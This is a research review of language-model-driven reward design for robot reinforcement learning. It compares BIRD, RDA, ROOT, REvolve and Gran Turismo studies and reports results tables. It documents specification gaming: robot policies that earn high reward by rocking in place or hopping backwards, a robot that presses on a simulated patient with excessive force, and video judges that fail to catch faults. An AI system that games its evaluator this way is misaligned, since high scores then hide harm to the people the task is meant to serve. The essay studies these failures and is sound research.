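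| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench probably have different causes. On Assistax, human raters gave higher scores than the benchmark because the arm reached a plausible position and the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient properly, so the benchmark's scores may have been more accurate. On HumanoidBench, the reference reward gave credit for upright, forward-moving behaviour that the raters didn't regard as walking or crawling.

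Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. In a larger sample, a minority of high-scoring policies might still look natural. But the researchers also wrote two policies by hand to see what the reference rewards would allow. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the learned policies.

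In HumanoidBench, most of the methods ranked their candidates by this same reference reward, so they selected for any behavior that scored well on it, including flailing limbs. A wider search would not have corrected this.

The most worrying example came from Assistax, where a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. The robot scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored badly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent the patient's preferences. A hard limit on contact force, like the limits Kim and colleagues set for walking robots, would have made such a policy unacceptable regardless of its score.

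Two raters can't establish what most people would consider natural. On the few clips that both rated, their scores had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. But the finding that a robot can score highly while rocking in place doesn't depend much on who rates the clips.

### Judging the robot by video

RDA was designed to detect behaviour that a score does not capture. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a humanoid told to push a package gently to a target can succeed by throwing it. Eureka's humanoid did this, and the success rate did not reflect the problem.

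RDA has GPT-5 split the instruction into smaller steps, such as standing behind the package and placing both hands on it. After training, GPT-5 watches videos of each policy, gives each step a score from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score.

In one round, the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso. GPT-5 gave the hand-placement step 0.5 and changed the reward for moving the package to

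progress × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

A robot with a left-hand contact of 0.8 and no right-hand contact now earns nothing for moving the package. If the formula had used the average of the two contacts, the robot would still have received 40% of the progress reward.

The table shows average results on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four object-handling tasks from HumanoidBench. Alignment measures how closely the robot followed the instruction.

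| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, dense | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | slightly above 42% |
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |

RDA's advantage in alignment is largest on the longer HumanoidBench tasks, where a robot can succeed in more unintended ways. But GPT-4.1, another language model, rated alignment from videos. RDA had chosen its rewards using similar ratings from GPT-5, while Eureka had not, so the test favoured RDA. If both models miss the same fault, the search can select a reward that produces it, and the behaviour will still be rated as aligned.

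BIRD reports a related weakness in its own video judge. The judge's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on high-scoring policies, roughly twice as much as on low-scoring ones, while human ratings differed by about 0.23 on both. The judge may have been right in some of these cases, since a high benchmark score can be wrong. But it had also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and nobody noticed until a person looked at the videos.

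*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test because it reports direct measurements of gaits as well as ratings by language models. The ROOT method saves every reward it tries, along with the trained policy and a description of its behaviour, so it can return to an earlier reward when later changes make things worse. It also has a language model watch the robot during the search. The table shows results for a simulated four-legged robot told to trot, which means moving diagonally opposite legs together. L2R and LAPP are two earlier methods.

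| Method | Language models' rating (1 to 5) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| L2R | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

The accuracy multiplies separate scores for staying up, keeping the right speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly, so one very low score brings the product close to zero. A robot with 0% accuracy may therefore have done several things well. Even so, L2R and ROOT received nearly the same ratings, although their measurements differed widely.

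ROOT's average rating over seven tasks was 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. People who compared videos of three gaits chose ROOT over the other methods 51% to 63% of the time, excluding ties, though 51% is barely better than chance. The trotting policy also worked on a real Unitree Go2 robot, where it stepped more regularly than the manufacturer's controller over seven or eight trials of each controller.

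When Sadikoglu and colleagues removed ROOT's record of earlier attempts, average accuracy on three tasks fell from 51% to 11%. Removing the video feedback as well lowered it to 2%. They evaluated one selected policy per task several times but didn't repeat the whole search, so the figures don't show how much the outcome depends on luck in the search.

### Keeping people in the loop

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) replaced the automatic score with human judgement. In each of up to seven rounds, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and ten people each compared 20 pairs of videos of the trained policies. The program turned their choices into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, and passed their comments to GPT-4.

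A new group of people then compared the best policies. In simulated driving, REvolve's policy received an Elo rating of 1575, compared with 1499 for Eureka's, 1397 for one trained on an expert-written reward, and 1586 for a human driver. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer REvolve's driving to Eureka's about 61% of the time, and to the human's about 48% of the time.

The researchers also trained new policies on the same rewards in heavier traffic. REvolve's reward again did better than the other two, but its runs ended after 135 of 1,000 steps on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000. The hand-written measure of driving quality gave REvolve 0.68 and the human driver 0.75, which makes them look much closer than they were.

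Collecting 200 comparisons per round is a lot of work. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare the policies and asked a person to comment only on the winner. The task was to win races in the video game Gran Turismo 7 while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the system wrote ten reward functions and trained policies on five of them.

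The baseline for the resulting cars was GT Sophy, a champion-level racing program whose reward experts had refined over time. A car counted as valid if it spent no more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy cars.

| Method | Valid cars | Finished higher than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
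| Several rewards per round, language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Removing the human comments worsened the results far more than trying fewer rewards did. The system could still produce fast cars without them, but most of these cars exceeded the limits on collisions or leaving the track. All the comments came from one of the researchers, so another person's comments might have worked better or worse.

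The language model judged fairly well which car was better, agreeing with people 74% of the time, while people agreed with each other 79% of the time. When it had only video, without the recorded positions and speeds, it agreed with people 63% of the time. A judge can therefore compare two cars nearly as well as a person and still fail to keep a series of revisions on course.

The system also used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to choose which five of the ten rewards to train with. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues later found that this score needed about 100 comparisons to predict success reliably. Their searches collected at most 40, so this filtering probably helped little.

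The weights remained a problem even when a language model chose them. When the researchers adjusted the weights of the generated rewards to match the system's best reward, their average correlation with it rose to nearly 1. The language model had usually chosen suitable terms, and the rewards differed mainly in their weights.

### What a wider search selects

Automated search has advantages over tuning by hand. It can try hundreds of rewards without getting tired or attached to one of them, and it often finds rewards that score better than experts' own. Because the rewards are readable code, an engineer can still audit the one it selects. A program can also repeat a whole search on new tasks, which is how BIRD found that most of the 30 design choices didn't reliably help.

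The same thoroughness makes the search better at finding mistakes in its evaluator. Suppose one reward in 50 leads to behaviour that the evaluator wrongly rates above everything else. A person who tries four rewards has about an 8% chance of finding one. A search that trains 40 policies has a 55% chance, and one that trains 400 is almost certain to find one. The person might also notice that the robot is rocking in place, but the search will keep the reward because it has the highest score.

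This is Goodhart's law applied to the choice of reward, and it can happen even when the learning algorithm and the language model work correctly. The BIRD researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as the methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the feedback, but their experiments don't test this. The Gran Turismo results suggest that even a few human comments can help, at least when the person can see what is wrong.

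### Has anyone tested for overfitting to a learner?

Nobody seems to have tested whether different learning algorithms rank rewards written by language models in the same order, as Booth and colleagues did for rewards written by experts.

The closest experiment, in *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), used a language model to write extra reward terms and extra inputs for the policy, then selected the combination that worked best with the algorithm TD3. The same combination also improved results with PPO and SAC. This is encouraging, but the improvement might have come from the extra inputs rather than the extra reward terms. The experiment also doesn't show whether a combination rejected under TD3 would have done even better with PPO or SAC.

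The other studies kept the learner fixed while comparing rewards. Ma, Liang and colleagues showed GPT-4 how training had gone, citing as a reason Booth and colleagues' finding that a reward's success depends on the algorithm. This feedback helps the language model fit the reward to the current learner, which is useful if the learner never changes but could make overfitting worse if it does. Hazra and colleagues tested their rewards in new driving environments, but not with a new algorithm.

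BIRD also used one learner per benchmark. For Meta-World, it used PPO with default settings because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward. Some of the differences between rewards in BIRD may therefore disappear with a stronger learner. A reward that scores much higher than the others with PPO may just be the one that helps a weak learner most.

The missing test would not be hard to run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* also used only PPO, but it comes with saved copies of its reward functions, so other researchers can retrain on them without using a language model again. With BIRD, someone could retrain on the 40 rewards from one search, first with the original algorithm to measure the noise and then with a different algorithm. This would take about as much computing as two more searches.
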